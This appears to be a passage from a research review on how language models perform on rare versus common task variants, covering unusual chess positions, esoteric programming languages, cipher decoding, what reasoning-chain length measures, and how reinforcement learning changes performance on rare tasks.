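The models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT rows use the notation that gives the start and end squares, and the last two rows use standard chess notation. Claude's loss and share of illegal moves on scattered positions are probably somewhat too high, because a 1,024-token limit cut off 200 of its 500 answers. The researchers counted a cut-off answer as an illegal move if it contained no legal move. Without the cut-off answers, 54% of Claude's moves were illegal.

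Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random legal moves in the openings, but were no better than random on scattered positions.

### What longer reasoning changed in chess

Moderate reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5's losses in all three groups, but a large gap in move quality remained. The reasoning also eliminated illegal moves in the random-play positions, even though none of those positions was in the database.

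Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning becomes less useful as positions become more unusual. GPT-5 used an average of about 3,400 tokens on an opening position, 11,800 on a random-play position and 17,000 on a scattered one. The percentage reduction in loss, divided by the number of tokens used, was 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in openings, 7.2% in random-play positions and 3.8% in scattered ones.

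This measure tends to make long reasoning look inefficient. A loss cannot fall by more than 100%, so a position that takes five times as many tokens will nearly always show a smaller percentage gain per token. The pattern reverses when the gain is measured in centipawns. By the table's figures, reasoning reduced the loss per 1,000 tokens by about 13 centipawns in openings, 31 in random-play positions and 33 in scattered ones.

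The researchers also report that reasoning widened the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions. In the table, the ratio of GPT-5's loss on scattered positions to its loss on openings rises from 15 to 31. But the ratio grew because the loss on openings fell almost to zero. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 780 centipawns to about 280. The results therefore do not establish the paper's conclusion that chains of thought mainly amplify memorization.

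### Whether the positions were equally hard

The three groups of positions differ in more than how familiar they are. The player to move is in check in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with 3.4% of the random-play positions and 0.4% of the openings. A player in check has to notice and answer the check, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. In one scattered position, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did not respond to a check. With moderate reasoning, it identified the check but chose a legal capture that lost 992 centipawns.

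Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards came when the model was in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 22% of the scattered positions where it was in check, but in only 0.9% of the others.

Pleiss and colleagues reply that checking whether a move is legal is a fixed procedure that needs no strategic judgement, so someone who had mastered it should become slower in strange positions but not less accurate. This argument is a good reason to treat the illegal moves as failures to apply a rule, but a weaker reason to blame unfamiliarity, because a noisy reasoner would also make more mistakes when it had more attacks to look for.

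Comparing openings with random-play positions is fairer because both groups have nearly full sets of pieces and few positions in either involve check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning still made illegal moves seven times as often in random-play positions as in openings. This is the study's best evidence of a frequency gap, and the gap disappeared with moderate reasoning.

Move quality is harder to compare, even between those two groups. Random moves leave pieces undefended, so an ordinary-looking move can lose one, whereas many sensible moves keep a well-known opening balanced. The researchers partly corrected for this by dividing each model's loss on legal moves by the loss from random legal moves. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself rather than from human games. With two seconds per position, it made no illegal moves. Its average loss ranged from 4 to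 54 centipawns across the three groups, so good moves were available, but even a specialist engine's loss varied more than tenfold.

No people attempted the positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which players looked for double checks on boards drawn with unfamiliar symbols. They were slower than with familiar symbols but still made errors less than 1% of the time. That experiment changed how the pieces looked, and looking for double checks is much simpler than choosing a move on a board of scattered pieces.

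For future work, the researchers suggest using rare but reachable positions with the same material and number of legal moves as common ones. They doubt a perfect match is possible, because an unusual arrangement of pieces is what makes a position rare.

Language models can also play poorly from the normal starting position. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models in full games, and OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort reached an Elo rating of 758 against engines, roughly a beginner's level. But full games soon leave familiar positions, so this rating reflects play in both familiar and unfamiliar positions.

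### Programming in languages with little public code

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took a similar approach to programming. They wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two integers or sorting a list, and asked models to solve each one in several languages. A solution had to pass all six tests for its problem.

Two of the languages, Python and JavaScript, are among the most widely used. The other five are esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any of four directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables and works only by applying functions to one another. Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

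Sharma and Chopra estimated how much public code exists in each language by counting the GitHub projects tagged with its name. The table lists these counts, from May 2026, alongside the scores of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released that March, at its highest reasoning setting. The last column shows its scores when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results.

| Language | Tagged projects | One attempt | With test results |
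|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not needed |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved all 80 problems in Python, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 each solved 79. None of them scored above 7.5% in any esoteric language. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 10% in Befunge-98. Every problem that any model solved in an esoteric language came from the easiest quarter of the set.

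Project counts are a rough guide to training data because projects vary in size, many have no tag, and a model can also learn a language from tutorials and forum posts. An earlier summary of *EsoLang-Bench* on the ICLR conference website gave an estimate of 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data for these languages than for Python, and the project page gave 5,000 to 100,000 times less. The newer counts give ratios from about 340 to more than 60,000.

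Accuracy is far lower in the five esoteric languages than in mainstream ones, but among those five it has no steady relationship with scarcity. GPT-5.4 did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra treat Befunge-98, like Brainfuck, as less scarce than Whitespace, which contradicts their own counts.

Giving the models three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. Letting them try each problem eight times also helped little. Examples seem more useful when a rare language resembles a common one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

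Test results helped GPT-5.4 most in Befunge-98, where it solved nine problems instead of two. Adding a second model to criticize the code did not improve results further. Sharma and Chopra did not vary the reasoning effort of any one model, so their experiment cannot show what longer reasoning contributed. They also limited each response to 32,000 tokens. If thinking tokens counted towards that limit, GPT-5.4 may have run out before finishing some programs.

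### Whether the languages were equally hard

Using the same 80 problems keeps the algorithms constant, but not the difficulty of writing the programs. Adding two integers takes one line of Python. In Brainfuck, each memory cell holds a number no larger than 255 and input arrives one character at a time, so the program has to handle digits, minus signs and carrying itself. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that such languages are hard by design.

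They still consider scarcity the more important cause, partly because AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and even some open research problems. But success at hard mathematics does not show that Brainfuck is no harder to write than Python. They make a better comparison with Rust, in which models remain accurate even though it has less public code than Python. But Rust is a practical language, so this comparison does not separate the effect of scarcity from that of awkward design either.

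One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only an interpreter (the program that runs the code) and the documentation given to the models. This shows that the tasks are possible and the documentation is adequate, but it is not a human baseline, and Sharma and Chopra do not present it as one. They suggest that a controlled test would need an invented language whose complexity stayed fixed while researchers varied how much of it a model saw in training.

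### The same problems with coding tools

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra reported very different scores on the same problems. They tested coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order, could run code any number of times, and could submit up to three solutions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

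| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium effort | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% |

Models first scored zero in Whitespace, but it later became the easiest of the four languages. The amount of public code had not changed, so scarcity alone cannot explain the earlier zeros. In the earlier test, models often added visible text to their programs, which the interpreter rejected. An agent can create a file, see the error and try again.

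In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. To add two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of working Brainfuck.

When Sharma and colleagues banned this strategy in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code, apart from a moderate drop for Opus with Rust. Much of the agents' success therefore came from turning a task in a rare language into one in a common language. But GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five problems it had solved in the earlier test, so being able to test and revise code freely also mattered.

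Written advice to use this strategy was not enough for the weaker agents. Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck problems with the advice, but it solved 64 with a small library of working Python tools. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Haiku solved only 7 even with the library.

More computation did not close the gap either. Extra interpreter runs helped Opus, but Haiku's score stayed near zero. On the first 20 Brainfuck problems, Opus solved more than Sonnet with fewer tokens because it found a reusable method earlier.

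With tools, GPT-5.4 had almost no gap between Python and the four rare languages, while Kimi K2.5 still had a very large one. Sharma and colleagues cannot inspect the models' training data, so they do not claim that the languages were new to the models.

### Different pictures of progress

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that newer models have improved slowly on unfamiliar chess positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss in the table falls by 68% on openings, 14% on random-play positions and 1% on scattered ones. The coding agents' near-perfect scores seem to conflict with this pattern.

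Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models were allowed to do. The chess comparison across model generations kept reasoning to a minimum, but with moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss on scattered positions was 66% lower than GPT-4o's. The chess models also had one chance to answer, without tools or feedback, whereas the agents could run their code and reuse what had worked on earlier problems.

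Without those tools, the programming results look more like the chess results. When the models could revise their code after seeing test results, o4-mini, released in April 2025, solved eight of 80 Befunge-98 problems, and GPT-5.4, released almost a year later, solved nine. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 when it worked as an agent, so the jump reflects a change in working conditions rather than a newer model.

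A chess test with similar freedom would let a model write a program to list the legal moves, which should prevent most illegal moves. To measure progress, researchers would need to test several generations of models with the same tools and the same range of reasoning settings. Neither study did this, and the newest models in both date from early 2026.

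## What longer reasoning on rare variants measures

On ordinary sentences, o1-preview decoded rot-12 about as accurately as rot-13 but used far more thinking tokens. The extra tokens may mean that rot-12 was still harder for the model in a way that accuracy did not reveal, but a chain of thought can also grow longer for other reasons.

A model may reason longer on a rare task because the task takes more steps. This can happen even when both tasks follow the same procedure, because the model may have memorized shortcuts for the common one. With f to s memorized for rot-13, for example, it can write the s at once, but in rot-12 it may have to count along the alphabet. Or the model may take the same steps in both tasks but check them more often in the rare one. It may also doubt a correct answer because the answer looks unlikely, as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did when a message decoded to nonsense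 words. Length may also depend on how closely a problem resembles the training examples rather than on how hard it is, so that an easy but unfamiliar problem leads to a long chain of thought.

| Explanation | Where the extra text should be | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Before the first complete answer | Work that the common variant does not need |
| More checking | Mostly after the first complete answer | The same steps again, whatever the answer looks like |
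| Doubt | After the first complete answer | Objections to the answer, mainly when it is unlikely |
| Distance from training examples | Anywhere | Nothing in particular, with a length unrelated to difficulty |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If the model needed more steps, the rare variant took more computation to solve, but if it was checking or doubting, it already had the answer and kept writing. Any of the four could explain GPT-5's long chains on scattered chess positions, where the benefit per token looked low or high depending on the measure.

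Longer reasoning does not always help. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, however long its reasoning chain was.

### Conflict with a first guess

The best evidence on doubt comes from *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They propose that a reasoning model forms a rough guess as soon as it receives a question, and keeps reconsidering if its reasoning leads to a different answer. When DeepSeek-R1 counted the letter r in "strawberry", for example, its guess was 2. Its chain of thought soon reached the correct answer, 3, but the model then wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" and recounted several times.

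The researchers extracted such guesses by making the model skip its reasoning. They started its chain of thought with a sentence saying that it would answer without more thinking, marked the chain as finished, and let the model write only an answer. They did this 64 times per question, with differently worded templates, because a model may lean towards several answers. Then they let it reason normally once and measured how far the guesses were from its final answer.

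For numerical answers, conflict was the average absolute difference between the guesses and the final answer. If half the guesses were 2, half were 3 and the final answer was 3, the conflict would be 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, it was the share of guesses that differed from the final answer.

Dang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning chains. The tasks included counting letters in words, logic puzzles and problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table shows the average token count for the half of the questions with less conflict, then for the half with more.

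| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 557 / 736 | 716 / 866 | 944 / 1,229 |
| Logic puzzles | 2,966 / 4,214 | 5,695 / 7,167 | 5,714 / 6,928 |
| AIME 2024 | 7,935 / 9,764 | 10,240 / 13,522 | 8,882 / 12,710 |

Reasoning chains were 21% to 43% longer when the guesses conflicted more with the final answer. The extra text came after the model first reached an answer. Before that point, chains on a given task were almost the same length at every level of conflict, which is evidence that extra steps did not cause the difference.

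Dang and colleagues go further and treat this constant length as a sign that the questions were equally complex. This assumes that a chain's length up to its first answer measures complexity, which is part of the dispute. Their conflict measure is also doubtful on AIME, which has only 30 questions a year and answers as high as 999. A model that tends to guess small numbers will be furthest off on questions with large answers, and those questions may differ in other ways.

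The researchers therefore tested whether conflict caused the extra text, using only R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one experiment, they deleted the question from the model's input once its reasoning reached an answer. The text after that point became 31% to 54% shorter, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on letter counting and rose on the logic and AIME problems, although the AIME gains were one question in the 2024 set and three in the 2025 set.

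Deleting the question could shorten a chain both by removing the text that prompted the first guess and by preventing the model from checking its work against the question. A more specific result comes from letter counting, where deleting the question reduced the difference in chain length between high-conflict and low-conflict questions from 31.5% to 15.2%, so about half of that difference depended on the question remaining available.

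The other experiment changed the model's guesses without changing the questions. The researchers took 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's guesses had been close and trained it further on statements giving wrong answers to them. Its reasoning chains on these questions became 28% longer than those of a control model trained on wrong statements about other words. For 500 questions with poor guesses, training on the correct answers made the chains 31% shorter than in the equivalent control.

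This is strong evidence that a conflicting guess can lengthen a reasoning chain, because the words took the same amount of counting before and after the training. Accuracy also fell by 6 points with the wrong statements and rose by almost 10 with the correct ones.

Dang and colleagues did not compare common and rare tasks, so applying their results to rot-12 is partly guesswork. But GPT-4's immediate answers were much closer to the correct sentence for rot-13 than for rot-10. If reasoning models' first guesses are also better for common ciphers, a rare cipher will produce more conflict, and therefore longer chains, even if it takes no more steps to decode. Unlikely messages should have the same effect, since a first guess will tend to be ordinary English.

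Teaching models to reason more briefly may not remove this difference. After training on concise solutions to the counting task, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B produced reasoning less than half as long as before, but it still used 27% more tokens on high-conflict questions than on low-conflict ones.

### Chain length in familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Outsiders cannot easily test whether the length of a commercial model's reasoning depends on how familiar the problem is, because they cannot inspect its training text and rarely have an exact measure of difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Performative Thinking?* by training a small model from scratch to find routes through mazes.

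Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid with a start and a goal. The researchers solved 500,000 mazes with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising route, judged by the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the distance left. They wrote out every operation as text, followed by the solution, and trained the model to produce such text. The number of A* operations exactly measured how much work a maze required and how long the model's chain should be.

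All the training mazes were generated with Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. On 1,000 new mazes of this type, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its chains tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. On mazes with randomly scattered walls, which can contain loops, chain length had no visible relation to the number of operations A* needed. On 100 open grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal, the model found a valid route only 5 times, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

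Palod and colleagues conclude that chain length reflects a problem's distance from the training data rather than its difficulty. Their results partly support this, since chain length tracked difficulty on familiar mazes but not on some unfamiliar ones. However, they show this with scatter plots rather than correlation coefficients, and they do not measure how far each type of maze is from the training data.

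A model whose reasoning length no longer tracks difficulty doesn't necessarily write more, because it could write too much on some unfamiliar problems and too little on others. The maze study's clearest case of excessive length is the open grids, but the model nearly always failed on them, whereas o1-preview solved most of its rare tasks. The study is therefore better evidence that length becomes an unreliable sign of difficulty on unfamiliar problems than that unfamiliarity alone explains o1-preview's longer chains.

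### Comparison with human response times

Another way to judge token counts is to compare them with the time people need for the same problems. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues did this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published one seven: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations between things, intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

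Problems that took people longer also tended to take DeepSeek-R1, the main model, more tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and ARC the most, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlation between R1's chain lengths and human response times as 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across tasks.

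The correlation across tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is calculated from only seven averages and may mostly reflect that grid puzzles take longer than sums. The comparison within tasks bears more directly on the question about rot-12 and rot-13. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so about two-thirds of the variation in chain length has some other source.

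Long questions can create part of such a correlation, since they take people longer to read and may lead a model to write more. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people and eight models short stories with a missing middle and asked which of two explanations fitted better. With question length held constant, the correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, and R1's was 0.33. The correlation for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model asked to think step by step, was 0.20, and the difference between V3 and R1 could be due to chance.

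Changing one feature of a problem at a time gives better evidence that longer chains contain more steps. Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, sums of two and three numbers, and one-digit and two-digit sums. They tested two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models produced longer chains on average for the harder version.

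*Critical Thinking* (2025) supports the same explanation with problems based on simple machines that move from one state to another. The chain length most likely to give a correct answer increased with the number of moves the machine made, but not with its number of possible states.

Neither result rules out an effect of frequency. A particular two-digit sum probably appears less often in text than 2 + 3, so Hu and Wang's harder sums were probably rarer too.

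Human response times also don't separate rarity from difficulty. People are slower with unfamiliar material, as chess players were when they looked for double checks on boards drawn with strange symbols. If both people and models take longer on rare problems, human response times and chain length will be highly correlated whether the cause is rarity or difficulty. De Varda and colleagues' results therefore support the conclusion that chain length is not arbitrary and that many of the same problems take both people and models longer, but they cannot show why a model reasons longer on a rare variant.

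Hu and Wang also describe several published objections to the study. One is that models can write long chains of reasoning even for "2 + 2", which suggests they have learned a habit of writing at length. Another is that two systems can behave alike but work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how much thinking problems take, not in the underlying algorithm.

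Reasoning length may also match human response times less closely on rare strings. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared reasoning tokens with response times on 50 items made from invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer, but the study found no general match between reasoning models and people. This is consistent with the maze results, although the sample is small and an invented word is not a rare version of a reasoning problem.

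Differences in training may explain why length followed difficulty better in the human comparison than in the maze study. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's chains correlated with human response times at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. The maze model also learned by imitation, while R1 and the GPT-OSS models learned partly through rewards for correct answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was also trained by imitation, so Dang and colleagues' two experiments on it might have turned out differently on R1 itself.

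### A test that could separate the explanations

A more decisive test would count tokens on common and rare tasks that are equally difficult, using a model whose chain of thought is readable. Shifts of 2, 3 and 4 would work well, because none has the symmetry of rot-13 and the middle one, rot-3, is the most common. If only the size of the shift mattered, rot-3 should take more tokens than rot-2 and fewer than rot-4. If it took fewer than both, the likely reason would be its familiarity.

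The researchers would use the same messages in all three ciphers, half ordinary sentences and half jumbles of equal length. They would also need several reasoning chains for each message, because chain length varies between attempts. When Arthur averaged GPT-OSS-20B's token counts over 25 attempts at a higher randomness setting, the correlation between token counts and human response times rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

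People who did not know the test's purpose could then mark where each chain first reached a complete answer and label every passage as a new step, a repeated check or an expression of doubt. Dang and colleagues counted words such as "wait", but a model can write "wait" before either a routine check or an objection. More detailed labelling is feasible, since *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) classified passages by type of mental process. It found that models proposed hypotheses more often on harder problems and in longer chains.

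Varying message length would help test the effect of distance from training examples. Decoding 80 letters takes twice as many steps as decoding 40, so the number of new steps should roughly double in every cipher. If total reasoning length grew steadily with message length in rot-3 but erratically in rot-2 and rot-4, the result would resemble the maze result.

Labeling a passage does not show whether the model needed it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in open reasoning models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. A further test could stop each chain at its first complete answer and have the model reply at once. If accuracy on rot-2 and rot-4 stayed the same, the model had not needed the rest of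 the chain.

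## How reinforcement learning changes performance on rare tasks

Outsiders cannot inspect o1-preview's training data to find out why it did so much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks, but researchers can get closer to an answer by training smaller models on data they choose, as in the maze study. In these experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes greatly improved performance on a rare task, but usually only when the model already succeeded at the task occasionally or had learned its parts elsewhere.

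### One step of training with checkable rewards

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure. The model receives a question and writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. A program scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the chains that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. The adjusted model then attempts new questions.

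The most common version compares each chain with the others for the same question. According to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), a chain's weight in the adjustment is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 16 chains are correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct chain gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 16 chains are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

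A correct answer receives the same reward in rot-12 as in rot-13. Task frequency still matters because it affects how often the model produces a correct chain of thought to reward.

### Why occasional success matters

If each chain has probability p of being correct, the probability that at least one of k chains is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 16 chains per question, the model would have a correct chain to learn from on about 81% of questions when p is 0.1, but on only about 1.6% when p is 0.001.

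A difference in skill at each step can produce a much larger difference in success on the whole task. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gets each letter right 80% of the time in a common cipher and 40% of the time in a rare one. It will decode 21% of seven-letter words correctly in the common cipher (0.8^7) but only 0.16% in the rare one (0.4^7). At first, nearly all the rewards will come from the common cipher, so the frequency gap will grow. If training continues until the model gets 99% of letters right in both ciphers, it will decode 93% of words in each and the gap will disappear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a related argument, that reinforcement learning can make individual steps more reliable and so produce long solutions the model did not write before.

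Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much occasional success reinforcement learning needs to teach a rare action. They trained small models from scratch on records of puzzle games played by an ideal Bayesian player, then applied reinforcement learning. When the right action was rare, a training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The researchers could predict which would happen from the expected number of groups with at least one success. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning the action.

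The table applies that figure to groups of 16 chains.

| Probability that one chain is correct | Groups with at least one success | Groups needed to expect 35 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 43 |
| 1% | 15% | 236 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 2,200 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | about 21,900 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the threshold of 35 changed with the model's size and the training settings. But it shows why rarity matters less in a long training run. A model could learn a task with a 0.1% success rate from several thousand questions, but not from 100.

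Chance also has a large influence near the threshold. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers applied reinforcement learning at different points during the model's training on next-word prediction. At some early points, the model improved in some runs but not in others, even though only the random starting conditions differed.

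### Rewards for likely answers

Reinforcement learning could also strengthen a preference for probable text. Suppose a model cannot tell from the coded letters whether a message is STAY or STAZ, and the ordinary word is correct in 95% of such training questions. If the model answers STAY 95% of the time and STAZ 5% of the time, it will be right in 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), compared with 95% if it always answers STAY. Always answering STAY therefore earns more reward, but it lowers accuracy on STAZ from 5% to zero.

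Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed this kind of change in their puzzle games. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose each action in roughly the same proportions as the players in their training data. Afterwards, they consistently chose whichever action the reward favoured.

Decoding every letter correctly would score higher than either strategy, so the reward also encourages careful decoding. But if most of the training answers are ordinary English, training does little to remove the model's remaining preference for it. This could explain why o1-preview still scored 45 points higher on likely messages than on unlikely ones, while its scores on ordinary messages were about equal in rot-12 and rot-13. Testing this explanation would require varying the share of training questions with nonsense answers, which none of these experiments did.

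### Rare tasks in models of different sizes

A model's success rate before reinforcement learning depends partly on its size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added two invented tasks to Dolma, a public collection of training text. They then trained versions of the open model OLMo with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used only next-word prediction, so their results cover what a model learns before reasoning training begins.

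Both tasks used 100 tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. In the comparison task, the tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to say how two of them compared. In the addition task, the tokens stood for numbers, and the model had to add two of them, wrapping around at a fixed limit as on a clock face. Each task had 10,000 possible examples. Half went into the training text and half were used for testing, so the model could not do well just by memorizing examples.

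Huang and colleagues varied the frequency of the tasks from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, an example appeared about once every 10 batches, where a batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller models did, and each model learned the more frequent tasks first. On the addition task, the only models that solved new examples were larger ones that had seen the task often.

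The researchers' proposed explanation is that features compete for limited space in the model. In their simplified mathematical model, a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces errors on that task. A model with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones. Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and has three features that reduce errors by 10, 5 and 1, while a rare task makes up 1% and has one feature that reduces errors by 20. The common task's features then have usefulness 9.9, 4.95 and 0.99, compared with 0.2 for the rare task's feature. The model needs room for four features to keep the rare task's feature, even though that feature reduces errors the most when its task appears.

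Small models also forgot rare tasks between examples. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of comparison examples constant but varied their spacing, from one in every batch to 100 in every hundredth batch. Models did worse when the gaps were long. Updates from training on ordinary text often disturbed the parts of the network used for the task in the 20-million-parameter model, but had almost no effect on those parts in the 1-billion-parameter model.

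This gives commercial models an advantage on rare tasks before they receive any reward. If a larger model retains enough of rot-12 to decode it correctly once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning can strengthen that ability. A small model that has forgotten rot-12 may never produce a correct answer to reward. However, the 1-billion-parameter study found that, on harder problems, the mix of training text influenced the benefit of reinforcement learning more than model size did.

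### How much earlier exposure is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) controlled both stages of training. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. The same calculation could appear in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Changing how common the context is therefore produces common and rare variants of the same task, much like wording Blocksworld in familiar or unfamiliar terms.

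One context was common during next-word prediction and appeared in problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. The other appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations, and the researchers varied how often it appeared. During reinforcement learning, they split 200,000 samples equally between the two contexts, and both included problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted as correct only if both the steps and the answer were right.

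When the rare context made up 0% or 0.1% of the earlier training text, reinforcement learning did not help the model use its skills in that context. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, although it had previously seen only two-operation examples in that context.

Half of the reinforcement learning samples came from the rare context, so a lack of practice at that stage cannot explain the failure at 0.1%. Based on the sampling calculation, the likely reason is that a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no useful feedback, however many questions it attempts.

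The 1% figure should not be treated as a general threshold. Rot-12 and reverse alphabetical sorting surely make up far less than 1% of web text, yet o1-preview did well on both. A commercial model learns from far more text than a model trained only on word problems, so even a tiny share can amount to many examples. It can also learn counting and the alphabet from other sources, whereas the word-problem model has fewer places to learn the vocabulary of an unfamiliar context.

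### Transfer to a changed card-game rule

Developers cannot include every rare task in reinforcement learning, so some improvement on rare tasks has to come from training on other tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on one version of a task helps with another, using a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

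The training rule counts a queen as 10, so a queen, a 2 and two aces (worth 1 each) can make 24 as (10 + 2) × (1 + 1). The test rule counts the queen as 12, so the same combination makes 28, and a correct answer is 12 × 2 × 1 × 1. A model that has memorized the value 10 will fail even though it can do the arithmetic.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers, using an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Both methods started from the same partly trained model, which solved 11.5% of problems under the changed rule. With equal computation, reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with left and right. Its accuracy on individual steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement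 learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

The difference between the two methods is large, but the improvement in the card game is small. The model solved only 15% of problems under the new rule, so the experiment shows some transfer rather than a general ability to follow rules. Some of the benefit may also come from letting the model revise its answers after a checker flagged mistakes. Training with 10 attempts improved performance under the new rule by about 6 points, compared with half a point for a single attempt.

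The results also depended on how much supervised fine-tuning the model received before reinforcement learning. Without any, its output rambled and reinforcement learning failed. With too much fine-tuning, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this. The second failure is more relevant to frequency gaps because it shows that rewards may not undo the common version of a task once a model has learned it strongly.

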